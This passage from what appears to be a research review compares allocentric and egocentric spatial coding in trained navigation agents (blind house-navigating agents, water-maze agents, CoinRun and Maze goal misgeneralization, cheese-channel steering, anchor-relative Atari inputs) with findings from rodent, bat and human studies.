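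The first reviewer also objected that boundary vector cells respond as soon as an animal enters a new environment, whereas the pipeline needs training on a set of room shapes before it responds correctly in all of them. But the abstract describes the pipeline's responses as robust in novel settings. Both could be true if the novel rooms were similar to the training rooms. Testing the network in a room with an entirely new shape, with its weights and memory frozen, would show whether it needs prior training on similar rooms.

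### Maps in agents without vision

The networks described so far learned to predict something. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) instead rewarded agents for reaching a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents couldn't see, hear or feel anything. At each step they received the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading, all measured relative to their starting position and heading. They could move forward 25 cm, turn 10° left or right, or stop.

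Wijmans and colleagues call this an agent-centric coordinate system because each episode has its own. But the coordinates stay fixed when the agent turns within an episode, so they are allocentric as this report uses the term. The simulator converted between frames and added up the agents' movements, so the agents didn't have to do either.

The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in unfamiliar houses, and their routes were roughly 63% as efficient as the shortest path. Memory was essential, because agents that could use only the current input almost never succeeded. To see what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues trained a separate network to draw a floor plan of the walkable areas from an agent's final memory. The overlap between the predicted and true plans (the area in both divided by the area in either) averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the memory of an untrained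 agent moved along the same routes.

The decoded plan was an allocentric, top-down map. The agents had no access to a house's own compass directions, so the plan presumably used the axes of the starting pose. The plan's format doesn't establish the memory's format, because the decoder had many layers and could have converted between frames, just as the nonlinear probe could compute disc colours in OthelloGPT. A memory of walls relative to the agent, together with the agent's position and heading, would contain everything needed to draw the same plan. A fairer comparison would train a second decoder of the same size to draw a plan centred on the agent and rotated to its heading.

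The researchers also gave a second agent the final memory of an agent that had reached its goal, then placed the second agent at the start. Its routes were about 85% efficient, and the memory helped it equally when it had to travel from the goal back to the start. It cut out loops that the first agent had made. When the first agent's route had been inefficient, the second strayed from that route by an average of 32 cm on the way out and 55 cm on the way back, so it wasn't only retracing the first agent's steps.

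The transplant tests the memory's origin better than its axes. On the outward journey, the second agent started in a different place from where the first agent had stopped, but facing the same way. Vectors from the first agent's final position would have been wrong until the second agent corrected for the move, but directions relative to the first agent's heading would still have been right. The second agent had also practised with transplanted memories, so it could have learned to make such a correction. A better test of the axes would be to train the second agent as before, then start it at new headings without further training.

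The clearest finding about single units was that some encoded egocentric information. A linear classifier predicted from the memory whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy, although the agents had no collision sensor. Using only 10 of the memory's 3,072 values, it still reached 96%. Those ten values fell into four clusters, corresponding to collisions, unobstructed forward moves and the two kinds of turn. All four describe what happened to the agent without reference to a place or compass direction.

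Among agents with a depth camera, the floor plan produced from the trained agent's memory scored lower on overlap than the untrained agent's (40.1% against 42.9%), but higher on a measure that gave equal weight to walkable and blocked areas (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues suggest that an agent with vision may need only a sparse record of places, because it can see the details when it gets there. The results also show that a random network can preserve much of the information in rich inputs such as depth images and exact coordinates.

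In another experiment, agents trained in a single house and received positions in the house's own fixed coordinates. They learned the shortest routes but never reached the goal in a new house. The agents trained on episode-based coordinates did transfer, but they had also trained in hundreds of buildings, so the comparison doesn't show whether the coordinates caused the failure.

### Direction-like and place-like units in a water maze

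In the Morris water maze, a rodent swims in a pool until it finds a platform hidden under cloudy water. Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a square version with the platform always near the south-east corner. The agent saw along 12 lines spread over about 57° in front of it, and each line gave the colour and distance of the nearest wall or poster. It could turn, move forward or do nothing, and it got a reward only at the platform. Unlike the blind agents, it did not receive its own position or heading.

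Liu and Borisyuk sorted the agent's routes into strategies, such as heading directly for the platform, trying a nearby corner first or circling the arena. They then mapped each unit's activity against position and compass heading. Some units preferred particular places and others particular directions. Late in training, agents with stronger direction tuning took direct routes more often, and the relationship was weaker for place tuning. Liu and Borisyuk suggest that direction mattered more because the platform never moved, so heading south-east was a good rule from most starting points. They say the difference could also come from how they scored the two kinds of tuning.

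They drew no egocentric maps, so the direction-like units might be responding to something ahead of the agent rather than to its heading. In the arena they studied most, the only landmark was a poster on the north wall. Suppose the poster is at the middle of that wall and a unit responds whenever the poster is in view. From anywhere along the south wall, the poster lies within 27° of north. The unit would therefore be most active there when the agent faced roughly north, and it would get a good direction score.

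One way to tell whether a unit represents heading or responds to the sight of the poster is to test it where the agent faces north but can't see the poster. In the north-east corner, for example, the poster is far to the left, so only a unit that represents heading should still be active. Moving the poster wouldn't distinguish the two, because a heading signal anchored to the poster would shift with it.

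The maps also depend on the agent's habits, because Liu and Borisyuk recorded activity along routes the agents chose. Some place maps show the loop that a circling agent followed. Agents in an arena with four identical walls had no cue to distinguish north from east. About a quarter of their routes looked direct, a quarter looked like corner tests and half looked like circling, as expected if they tried the corners in turn. This arena would provide a useful check on the maps, because a unit's preference for a single compass direction there would result from uneven sampling.

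Some agents had extra prediction tasks during training, such as naming the wall they were facing or the quarter of the arena they were in. The first encouraged direction-like units and the second place-like ones. Both tasks supply labels in world coordinates, so the problem of target encoding arises again. The extra tasks also complicate the link between tuning and strategy, because those that improved tuning often improved navigation too. A comparison across agents with different tasks could therefore show a correlation even if the units did nothing to guide the agent.

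### How close the match to animal cells is

World coordinates entered these studies at different points, which affects how much each allocentric result reveals about the network.

| Study | World-fixed coordinates supplied in training | What the researchers mapped or decoded |
|---|---|---|
| Cueva and Wei | Input and target | Position in the arena and direction of movement |
| Banino and colleagues | Target | Position in the arena and heading |
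| Uria and colleagues | None | Allocentric and egocentric responses |
| Wijmans and colleagues | Input | A floor plan fixed to the world |
| Liu and Borisyuk | Only in some extra tasks | Position in the arena and heading |

The Spatial Memory Pipeline is the most informative of these, because its units developed both kinds of response from egocentric signals. It supports the claim that a network can learn an allocentric frame without being given one. It doesn't support the claim that navigation generally leads networks to learn one, because agents with depth cameras gave mixed results and the pipeline itself depends on separate modules. More recent agents don't necessarily help answer this question. Shani and Dayan's 2026 agent, for example, had both frames built in.

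The networks resemble animals most closely in how individual maps look. The resemblance is weaker where experimenters have tested what controls a cell's firing, as with grids in a square box or wall codes in a new environment. A similar map also can't identify the brain's learning objective, because networks trained to output coordinates, imitate place cells or predict views have all produced units that researchers named after types of brain cells.

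The boundary vector units in the Spatial Memory Pipeline and the border units in Cueva and Wei's network can have similar activity maps, but inserting a wall would distinguish them, because only the pipeline's units could respond to the sight of it.

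## Where trained agents locate their goals

An agent can represent its surroundings in one frame and pursue its goal in another. A rat with a good map of a room might still reach its food just by turning left at the usual spot. Psychologists have long used a plus-shaped maze to test whether an animal is heading for a place or repeating a turn.

### Place learning and response learning

Suppose a rat always starts in the south arm of a cross-shaped maze and finds food at the end of the west arm, so it turns left at the junction. The experimenter then releases it from the north arm. If it goes west again, it has learned a place, which is an allocentric goal. If it turns left again and ends up in the east arm, it has learned a response, which is egocentric.

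Packard and McGaugh (1996) gave rats this test after about one week of training and again after about two. Most untreated rats went to the same place on the first test and made the same turn on the second. In other rats, the researchers silenced either the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, with an anaesthetic just before the test. On the first test, silencing the hippocampus removed the preference for the place, while silencing the caudate nucleus made no difference. On the second, silencing the caudate nucleus made the rats go to the old place again. These rats had kept the allocentric goal even after the egocentric one began to guide their choices, so the plus maze shows which goal an animal is using but can miss others it has learned.

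Going west from the north arm doesn't prove that the rat has a map, either. Wolbers and Wiener point out that an animal at the junction of a plus maze can see the whole space, so it can approach the goal without working out its own location. The rat might also have learned a compass direction rather than a place, and go west at any junction. To check, the experimenter could slide the maze west until its east arm ends where the food used to be. A rat looking for the place would now go east, while one following the compass direction would still go west.

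The Morris water maze has similar problems. Rats with hippocampal damage have trouble finding the hidden platform when their starting point varies, but little or none when they always start from the same point. From a fixed starting point, a rat takes the same route whether it heads for a place, follows a compass direction or repeats a sequence of turns. The result therefore doesn't establish that the hippocampus handles allocentric goals and other regions handle egocentric ones, as researchers often conclude. Another common control uses a visible platform, but Wolbers and Wiener object that this version requires no spatial learning.

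### Agents that go where the target used to be

The same logic applies to artificial agents if researchers move the target after training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with agents that learned two video games from the picture on the screen. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training. The agents trained on 100,000 levels, too many for them to succeed by memorising a few routes.

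When the researchers moved the coin, the CoinRun agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the top right corner. Both agents could still navigate well, but they pursued a proxy goal that had matched the intended goal only during training.

The share of coins an agent collects may not show whether it seeks them out, because many coins lie on its way. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. It didn't seek out the coin and kept moving to the right past it.

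In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to pursue the coin itself when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. If an agent that ignores coins still hits about 55% of them by accident, it would miss the reward in fewer than 1% of all training levels, yet this changed what most agents learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another remedy, in which agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere.

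The Maze agents needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a square region in the top right corner, and agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied 15 of these agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), with training regions ranging from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15 squares. They looked most closely at the agent trained with a 5-by-5 region, which reached the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 mazes where the cheese lay outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged.

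| Game | Position of the target in training | Behaviour when the target could be anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Always at the right-hand end | Generally ran past the coin to the end |
| CoinRun | Random in 2% of levels | Much more likely to pursue the coin |
| CoinRun | Anywhere in the rightmost 20% | Found coins throughout the level |
| Maze | Top right square, or top right 2 by 2 | Did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 by 5 |
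| Maze | Top right 5 by 5 | Reached the cheese in 71.4% of mazes with diverging routes |

The games may differ because an agent loses more reward by following the proxy in one than in the other. If the cheese is never far from the corner, an agent can go to the corner and then look for the cheese without losing any reward. An agent that runs right without looking for the coin loses the reward whenever the coin is off its path, so training discourages the habit.

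### A place or a direction

An agent that moves right in CoinRun could be trying to reach the wall at the right-hand end of the level or just following a direction. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or come back, so the result suggests that this agent had learned a direction.

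The same network has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic had learned something closer to a place. Its estimate was highest when the agent was just left of the end wall, where the coin had been in training, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference over 950 images. The actor and critic share most of their layers, so a researcher couldn't tell which goal the agent would pursue from finding the end of the level encoded in those layers alone.

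The permeable wall doesn't show whether "right" means right on the screen or straight ahead for the agent, since an agent running right is also running forwards. Starting the agent in the middle of a level, facing left, could distinguish the two meanings.

What an agent can learn also depends on what the picture shows. Maze and CoinRun both belong to a suite that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) describe in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They mention a special version of Maze that shows only a small patch around the mouse, which implies that the standard version shows the whole maze from a fixed viewpoint. CoinRun's view probably moves with the agent, since the suite's documentation, *Procgen Benchmark*, lists an agent-centred view as the default and *Understanding RL Vision* calls the original CoinRun a side-scrolling game.

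The image doesn't rotate when the agent turns in either Maze or CoinRun, so Maze shows everything at its world position, while CoinRun shows where things are relative to the agent, along axes fixed to the world. A CoinRun agent far from the end of the level can't see the wall there or tell how far away it is, but it can always move right. This may be one reason the actor learned a direction.

### Three readings of "it goes to the corner"

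When the mouse goes to the top right corner, it could be heading for a fixed place, following a fixed compass direction (up and to the right), or using a rule about turns relative to its heading. A turn rule could get it there because, as Mini and colleagues note, these mazes have no loops, so a mouse that always keeps the wall on its right will eventually visit every square. However, it would explore many dead ends and pick up any cheese it passed.

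A turn rule is also unlikely here because Langosco and colleagues' network has no memory and receives one picture at a time. It could turn right relative to the mouse's heading only if the picture showed which way the mouse was facing. The mouse's actions, which are up, down, left, right and doing nothing, don't depend on heading either.

The first two readings are harder to tell apart because the mouse starts at the bottom left in the usual mazes, so the top right corner is both a place and a direction. The mouse also can't start beyond the corner. Leaving room beyond the target during training solves this. Suppose an agent trains only on mazes that fill the lower left 13-by-13 block of the 25-by-25 grid, with the cheese always at (13, 13), counting from the bottom left. The test mazes use the whole grid and contain no cheese, and the mouse comes to a T-junction at (19, 19), above and to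 the right of the old target.

In one test, the mouse comes up a corridor from below and has to choose left or right. In the other, it comes along a corridor from the left and has to choose up or down. The left arm in the first test and the down arm in the second lead back to (13, 13).

| What the agent has learned | Arriving from below | Arriving from the left |
|---|---|---|
| Go to (13, 13) | Left | Down |
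| Go up and to the right | Right | Up |
| Turn right | Right | Down |
| Turn left | Left | Up |

Each rule gives a different pair of choices, so the two tests can tell all four rules apart, but only when used together. An agent that seeks the top right corner of any maze would also choose right and up. An outer wall that agents can pass through could distinguish such an agent from one that heads in a direction, as it did in CoinRun.

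The existing results don't settle the matter. Some of the original mazes are smaller than the grid and have padding around them, so their top right corners may fall at different points in the picture. The agent may therefore have learned to look for a corner rather than a fixed square. Mini and colleagues also found mazes in which the mouse reached neither the cheese nor the corner, which doesn't fit a simple goal of reaching either.

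### What decides between the cheese and the corner

Mini and colleagues tried to predict the agent's choice from the layout of the maze. Their model used three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the square where the routes diverged, and the number of steps between the cheese and that square. It predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when any of the three distances was larger.

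The effect of straight-line distance is surprising because a mouse can't walk through walls. If an agent's only goal were to reach the cheese quickly, its behavior would depend on the number of steps instead. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of getting it. They are less sure of the effect of straight-line distance than of the effect of steps, since the two distances are closely related.

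The corner still mattered in agents with varied training. Mini and colleagues fitted the same model to agents with training regions from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15. For every agent, cheese further from the corner was less attractive.

These distances show what influences the choice but not which frame the network uses, because distance doesn't depend on the frame's axes. Finding the frame requires looking inside the network.

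### The cheese channels

The maze agent uses a convolutional network, which processes an image through a series of layers. Each layer contains channels, which are grids of activations corresponding to positions in the image. Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through the network, with 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations. They looked at the activations as they moved the cheese and found 11 channels whose activations followed it.

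They tested these channels by replacing their activations with ones from another maze. If the channels mainly encode the position of the cheese, the replacement should have little effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the agent's most probable move at the point where the routes diverged. This happened in 11% of cases when the cheese positions matched and in 40% when they differed. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information.

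A second test gave weaker support. Averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, replacing the cheese channels' activations changed the action probabilities by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and 1.26% when it was in a random place. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.60% and 0.54%. The position of the cheese therefore mattered only for the cheese channels, but much of their effect didn't depend on it. Averaging over every square may hide large effects at the few squares where the agent has a real choice.

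The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting a single activation in one channel to a large positive value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route to that square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all 11. Even at 0.695 per step, the mouse would follow a ten-step route exactly in fewer than 3% of attempts, though it could still arrive after a detour.

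Moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than any of these edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were also harder to target. The edits compete with the mouse's tendency to go to the corner but don't replace it.

Another edit gives better evidence about the point from which the network measures the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues took the difference between the activations with and without cheese while the mouse was at its starting square. Subtracting this difference often made the agent behave as though the cheese weren't there, even when the mouse was elsewhere in the maze. If this layer had encoded the cheese's position relative to the mouse, the subtraction should have stopped working once the mouse left the start. The subtraction also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was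 within about two squares of its original position. Both results fit a code for the cheese's position in the image.

They made a similar edit for the corner by comparing a maze with a modified version in which the mouse could get closer to the extreme top right. Adding the difference made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to. The T-junction tests could show whether the edit represents a place or a direction.

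### Why a convolutional map inherits the image's frame

The frame of the cheese channels is largely a consequence of how convolutional networks work. In a simple convolutional layer with one input channel, the activation at row i and column j is

a(i, j) = f(Σ w(u, v) x(i + u, j + v) + b)

where x is the input, f is a fixed nonlinear function, b is a constant, and the sum runs over a small neighbourhood of offsets u and v. The weights w are the same everywhere in the image. If the weights respond to the colour and shape of cheese, the channel becomes active wherever the cheese appears. Moving the cheese to the right moves the activity to the right by a proportional amount, apart from effects at the edges and from reducing the image's resolution. Cheese 20 squares from the left edge of the 25-square maze, for example, produces activity about 13 positions from the left edge of the 16-position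 channel.

In Maze, the picture is fixed to the world, so the channel gives the cheese's world position. If the picture were centred on the mouse, the same weights would give a world-aligned vector from the mouse to the cheese. With a view through the mouse's eyes, they would show where the cheese appears relative to the mouse's heading. Even a network with random weights would produce feature maps in the frame of its input image. The cheese channels are therefore evidence that the agent represents its goal and acts on it, but weak evidence that training favours allocentric goals.

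The later layers are more informative, because choosing a move requires more than the position of the cheese. In a straight corridor with cheese in column 20, a mouse in column 5 has to go right, while a mouse in column 23 has to go left. The network has to combine the positions of the mouse and the cheese with the layout of the walls. It might compute a vector from the mouse to the cheese, or choose a move directly from the whole map. As explained earlier, a linear probe could find the vector in either case. A better test would be to make the same edit to the supposed vector with the mouse in two different places and see whether the apparent target moves with the mouse.

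### An agent with several goals

A later study, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, looked at an agent trained on Heist, a maze game in which the player collects up to three keys, opens the matching locks and takes a gem. The keys come in a fixed order of blue, green and red. In a cross-shaped test maze without locks, the agent could go straight to any of the four objects, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time.

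In this agent, the same channels responded to all four objects at different strengths. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent pursue the green key 94% of the time. According to the study, strongly negative activity marks the regions the agent still has to visit and fades as the agent collects each object. Raising all the activations may therefore make the game look further along than it is.

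When the researchers set the activations for three arms of the cross to zero, the agent went to the fourth arm every time. When they shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the edited arms. The edits therefore affected locations, not types of object. But from the centre of a cross, each arm is both a place and a compass direction, so the agent's choices don't show which of the two it avoided.

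Linear probes suggest how the network uses information about objects to choose its moves. A probe for the current target was 99.3% accurate in the third convolutional layer and 76.8% accurate in the second fully connected layer, where every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. A probe for the direction of movement improved only from 63.6% to 67.3% between the same layers. Much of the information about direction was therefore already present in the earlier layer, although the study describes the network as choosing a goal first and then planning the route. Most of the results also come from one stage in the training of one small network.

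### Goal direction in animal brains

Some cells in the hippocampus, a region better known for allocentric place cells, encode the direction of a goal egocentrically. Sarel and colleagues (2017) recorded from the hippocampus of bats flying to a landing platform and found cells tuned to the platform's direction relative to the bat's heading. Some kept this tuning when a curtain hid the platform, so their tuning didn't depend on the bat seeing it.

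Ormond and O'Keefe (2022) found a related pattern in rats that crossed a maze of movable platforms. Many place cells fired most when the rat was heading in a particular direction relative to some point in the room. These points tended to cluster near the goal, and when the researchers moved the goal, the points shifted towards its new location. These cells use both frames, since the point is fixed in the room while the preferred direction is relative to the rat's heading.

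The maze agent may have less need for such a code than a bat, which has to steer relative to its own body. The mouse's moves are fixed to the screen, so the agent never has to convert its goal's position into an egocentric direction. An agent trained on the same mazes with the moves "turn left", "turn right" and "go forward" would be a better comparison.

Brain imaging studies, which average over many cells, have found both kinds of goal code in people. Shine, Valdés-Herrera and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence for allocentric boundary and goal direction information*, had 28 people learn a virtual environment and then judge the compass direction of objects in it during a brain scan. They trained separate classifiers to read goal direction and boundary direction from patterns of brain activity. They could read goal direction from the front parts of the entorhinal cortex and subiculum, but only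 boundary direction from the back parts.

The front of the human entorhinal cortex corresponds to the lateral entorhinal cortex in rodents, where Wang and colleagues found egocentric cells, some of them tuned to goals. In humans, Shine and colleagues found an egocentric goal signal only in the front subiculum. This is hard to reconcile with a simple division of the entorhinal cortex into egocentric and allocentric parts. However, the human participants were judging compass directions, which could have favoured allocentric signals.

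*Disentangling reference frames in the neural compass* (Dutriaux, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used the opposite task. People imagined facing one wall of a familiar virtual room and recalled whether an object was in front of them, behind them, or to their left or right. Someone who imagined facing east, for example, should have placed an object by the north wall on the left. Each object appeared in all 16 combinations of compass direction and egocentric direction, so the researchers could test for each kind of direction separately.

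They also identified a problem with earlier evidence for allocentric codes. A person who remembers a room from one main viewpoint can represent every compass direction as an angle from that view, so that "east" means "90° to the right of how I first saw the room". The participants had first seen each room facing the same wall, so a brain region that distinguishes compass directions could be using these angles. "Left" and "behind", by contrast, depend on the direction the person imagines facing at that moment.

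In the superior parietal and retrosplenial regions, activity distinguished the imagined facing directions and the egocentric directions of the goal, but not its compass directions. The two kinds of pattern were also correlated when the researchers expressed facing direction as an angle from a reference view, which suggests that both used an egocentric frame. Only the left entorhinal cortex showed an allocentric goal code that was stronger in people who said they usually navigate with a map-like view from above. This is a correlation across 33 people, but it suggests that people doing the same task in the same room can differ in the frame they use for a goal.

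## Experiments that change the frame of the input

The maze agent's code for the cheese followed the frame of the picture it received. Researchers can test how much the input's frame matters by keeping the task the same and changing only how they present it, for instance by centring the picture on the agent or replacing "go north" with "go forward". Such experiments could show which input makes learning easier and which frame the trained network uses internally, but most measure only scores, which address only the first question. The input's frame doesn't determine the internal one, because a network that receives world coordinates can subtract its own position from everything else, and one that receives an agent-centred view may be able to compute its position in the world.

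### When relative coordinates help

Suppose an agent on a 20-by-20 field sees an apple three steps to its east. The correct move is east wherever the pair is on the field. There are 17 × 20 = 340 such placements, and an agent that receives absolute coordinates gets a different input for each. In coordinates relative to the agent, every placement gives the same input, (3, 0), so whatever the agent learns from one applies to the rest.

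This works because a shift cancels out. If everything in the scene moves by the same amount b, then

(p_object + b) − (p_agent + b) = p_object − p_agent

If the axes also follow the agent's heading, rotating the whole scene doesn't change the coordinates either, because the axes rotate with it. Relative coordinates therefore help when a task has the matching symmetry, so that shifting or rotating the scene doesn't change the right action. Chess engines that flip the board for Black use a symmetry of this kind.

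Relative coordinates hurt performance when absolute position matters. Suppose a corridor has nine identical squares and an invisible reward on the fifth. An agent on square 3 should go right and an agent on square 8 should go left, but both see the same thing, so no rule based only on the current view can be right for both. Giving the agent its world position would solve the problem. A lamp at one end of the corridor would too, because the agent could work out its position from its distance to the lamp.

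A task can also be symmetric under translation but not rotation. In the arcade game Boulder Dash, boulders fall towards the bottom of the screen. Shifting the whole scene doesn't change which boulders are dangerous, but rotating it does, because a boulder two squares above the agent can fall on it and one two squares to its right can't. If the game rotates each picture so that the agent always faces up, a boulder straight ahead could be dangerous or harmless.

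### Agent-centred views in simple games

Charniak (2020), in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, tested agent-centred views on a 7-by-7 grid with walls around the edge. The agent had 100 moves to reach a reward. Charniak trained it on up to 16 layouts, then tested it on 10 layouts with rewards on squares that had never held one in training, and repeated the procedure 20 times. One version saw the grid in a fixed position, and another saw it with the agent always at the centre. A third also had rotation and mirror symmetry built in, so it used the same weights for every rotated or reflected version of a view. The table shows the percentage of test layouts each version solved.

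| Training layouts | Fixed grid | Agent-centred | Agent-centred, with built-in symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28 | 90 | 100 |
| 8 | 24 | 93 | 100 |
| 4 | 26 | 88 | 97 |
| 2 | 20 | 62 | 91 |
| 1 | 18 | 35 | 89 |

With the fixed grid, the network had never learned what a reward on the test square meant. In the agent-centred view, most inputs from the same test layout are familiar. For example, with the reward at (1, 1) and the agent at (4, 4), the agent sees the reward at the same offset as in a training layout with the reward at (2, 2) and the agent at (5, 5). The centred view helped even though it needed a larger grid, 11 by 11, to keep every square visible.

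Charniak's network had only one layer of weights after the step that encodes the objects, and Charniak expects that a much larger network with far more training could learn the significance of the reward's position from the fixed grid. But deeper networks have similar trouble when training levels are few. In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) trained networks with three convolutional layers on arcade games. They centred the picture on the agent, rotated it to match the agent's heading, and cropped it to the immediate surroundings. With rotation, they also converted the agent's actions back to the game's own directions. Agents with these views did better on new levels, even after training on only five. But cropping also hides everything far from the agent, so it changes more than the frame.

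An input that suits a network may not suit a person. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) gave their agents egocentric views of a coin-collecting game to help them generalise. Human players in pilot tests found these views confusing, so the researchers gave the players a fixed view of the room.

### Anchor-relative coordinates in Atari games

In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of coordinates without changing what the agent could see. They trained agents on 13 Atari games, replacing the picture with a list of the objects on the screen and each object's type, position and velocity. In the absolute version, they measured positions from a corner of the screen. In the relative version, they chose one object as the anchor, usually the one the player controls, and subtracted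 its position and velocity from those of every object.

Both versions used the same transformer and the same training of 10 million steps, with five random seeds. The researchers repeated the comparison with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network that receives all the objects as one long row of numbers. They also trained a convolutional network on the pixels.

They then tested the trained agents with the whole scene shifted within the frame and, separately, with the game itself altered, for instance by hiding the opponent in Pong. Each test covered 10 of the 13 games. In the table, a score of 0 means random play and 1 means human level. All the figures are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results to limit the effect of extreme ones.

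| Network | Coordinates | Score | Loss when the scene shifts | Loss in altered games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Absolute | 0.54 | 50% | 30% |
| Transformer | Anchor-relative | 1.10 | 1% | 4% |
| MLP | Absolute | 0.62 | 44% | 62% |
| MLP | Anchor-relative | 0.77 | 5% | 7% |
| Convolutional | Pixels | 0.69 | 88% | 7% |

Relative coordinates doubled the transformer's score, but the gain varied between games. In Asterix, its average rose from 10,848 points to 213,542, while in Freeway it rose from 31 to 32. In Boxing, the transformer averaged −11 with absolute coordinates and 90 with relative ones. The MLP reached 93 in Boxing with absolute coordinates, so these contained the information needed to play the game well, but the transformer did not learn to use it.

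The architecture may explain this, because the transformer first processes each object separately and can't compare an object's position with the player's until its attention layers combine them. The MLP can subtract one position from the other in its first layer. Part of the rise from 0.54 to 1.10 may therefore come from this transformer's difficulty with absolute coordinates, and other designs may gain less, as the MLP did.

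The agents with relative coordinates lost almost none of their score when the scene shifted, but this was guaranteed because their input is identical before and after a shift. Derstroff and colleagues therefore attribute the small losses to chance variation between test games. The agents with absolute coordinates lost about half their score, which is the more informative result.

The smaller losses in altered games are harder to explain. Hiding Pong's opponent isn't a shift, so the symmetry argument gives no reason to expect relative coordinates to help. Yet the transformer's score fell from 18 to −20 with absolute coordinates and stayed at about 13 with relative ones. Relative coordinates didn't protect against every change, though. On the second level of Ms. Pac-Man, the transformer's score with them fell from 2,449 to 214. The average loss of 4% can hide a failure like this because the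 interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter of the results.

The Atari results concern only shifts of the origin. The player's object has no meaningful heading in these games, so Derstroff and colleagues moved the origin to the anchor and kept the screen's axes, which makes the coordinates a world-aligned vector code.

### What a badly chosen anchor does

To test rotation as well, Derstroff and colleagues built a game called Tag, in which objects have headings. The player steers around a square arena and tries to catch a target that tends to flee. Five distractors move like the target, and two landmarks stay still. The researchers measured every object's position and heading relative to one of four anchors, and counted catches in 500 steps.

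| Coordinates | Transformer | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Relative to the player | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| Relative to the target | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| Relative to a landmark | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Relative to a distractor | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Coordinates relative to a landmark, like coordinates relative to the player, don't change when the whole scene shifts. But agents that used landmark-relative coordinates did no better than agents that used absolute ones, so this invariance doesn't explain why player-relative coordinates make the chase easier to learn.

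The useful symmetry in Tag involves only the player and the target. If both shift together to another part of the arena while the landmarks stay put, the player should still steer the same way. The player's and target's coordinates stay the same under this shift only if the frame is anchored to one of them. Anchoring it to a distractor adds variation, because every coordinate then changes whenever the distractor moves.

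In the tag experiment, Derstroff and colleagues changed the origin and the axes together when they expressed the input relative to the player, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from each. A version with the origin at the player's position but the axes fixed to the arena would separate the two effects. The axes probably matter here, because the player steers relative to its own heading.

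Absolute position hardly matters in Tag. When the researchers removed the landmarks during testing, the transformer with the player as its anchor still made 21.9 catches, although it had no objects left from which to work out its place in the arena. In games where position does matter, an agent can work it out from fixed objects, like the lamp in the corridor. The researchers also trained agents to play table football with the ball as the anchor. The list of objects included the goals, so an agent could tell where the ball was on the table from the goals' positions relative to the ball. Against the transformer with absolute coordinates, the transformer with relative coordinates conceded only 73 of 50,000 goals.

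Pong may be an exception, since the transformer averaged 18 with absolute coordinates and 13 with relative ones. Derstroff and colleagues suggest that the game may be harder without absolute position, but say they need more data. The MLP averaged 18 with either kind of coordinates, which is evidence against that explanation.

### Judging what another agent can see

Sometimes the useful origin is an agent other than the one that is learning. Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, based a task on experiments in which a subordinate chimpanzee took food that a dominant one couldn't see. Their simulated subordinate earned 1,000 points for eating food outside the dominant's field of view and lost 1,000 for eating food inside it.

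The researchers first removed the navigation and trained a network only to judge, from the starting position, whether the dominant could see the food. With allocentric input, the network exceeded 90% accuracy after four passes through the training data. With egocentric input centred on the subordinate, it reached only about 83% after 20 passes.

The layout of the task can explain much of this difference. The dominant and the food each start on one of the same 25 squares, and the dominant faces one of four ways, which gives 25 × 24 × 4 = 2,400 arrangements. The subordinate always starts in the left-hand column, facing east. In room coordinates, an arrangement looks the same whichever row the subordinate starts in, but in the egocentric view it shifts up or down depending on that row. If the subordinate can start in any of the 11 rows, as the number of examples implies, the egocentric view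 has 11,200 distinct arrangements to learn.

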